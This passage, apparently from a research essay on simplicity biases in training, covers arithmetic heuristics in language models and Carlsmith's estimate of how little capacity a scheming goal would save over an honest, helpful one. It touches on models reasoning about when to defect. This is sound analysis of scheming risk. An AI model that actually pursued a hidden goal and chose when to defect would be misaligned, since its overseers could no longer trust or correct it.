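### Arithmetic by heuristics

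Arithmetic is a good test of whether training replaces heuristics with a compact procedure when one exists, although it is not a search problem. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05" more than those of any other numbers, and the paper classifies it partly as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6.

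Such a neuron is narrow, but it covers more cases than an entry in a lookup table. For addition alone, 18 ordered pairs of non-negative whole numbers have a sum from 4 to 6, and one set of weights can help with all of them. Pressure toward shared circuits could therefore favor heuristics like this over memorized sums without producing a single algorithm for addition.

The small networks that learned the rotation algorithm trained only on modular addition, for thousands of passes through the same data. A language model trains on arithmetic mixed with other text, usually with far less time for weight decay to act. More training might therefore lead it to a more compact method. Alternatively, overlapping heuristics may need less norm than an exact algorithm in a network that has to do many other things. Comparing the norms of the two mechanisms at equal accuracy would help distinguish these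 explanations.

### How much simpler could one goal be?

Even if training selected search, it would not necessarily select a dangerous objective. Carlsmith estimates how much capacity a model could save by having the simplest possible goal, such as one that leads to scheming, instead of a more complicated goal like being honest and helpful. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so leaving one out would save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

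The real saving is probably much smaller, because a capable model needs these concepts anyway to understand the world. A simpler goal saves parameters only on the link that makes the model pursue one concept rather than another. If the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith offers this as a rough intuition and expects the details to be tricky.

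The saving in norm would be just as small. Fifty weights of size 0.02 add 0.02 to the squared norm, compared with 400 million for a trillion such weights. Almost any difference in how well the two goals fit the training data would outweigh the saving. Scheming may also need extra parameters for reasoning about when to defect, which could cancel it.

The estimate changes if each extra bit halves a model's prior probability. A difference of 50 bits would then make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as probable. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models in this way. He also doubts that very strong selection for simple goals could make a model trained to collect gold coins want to maximize hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal.

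These estimates assume that a model stores its goal separately from the procedure that pursues it, which Carlsmith considers doubtful. The Sokoban network is a counterexample. Its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 per step, but activity in its plan channels does not reflect path length. The network still tends to choose short paths, because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. That preference comes from the way the network plans, so there is no separate description of it for training to simplify.
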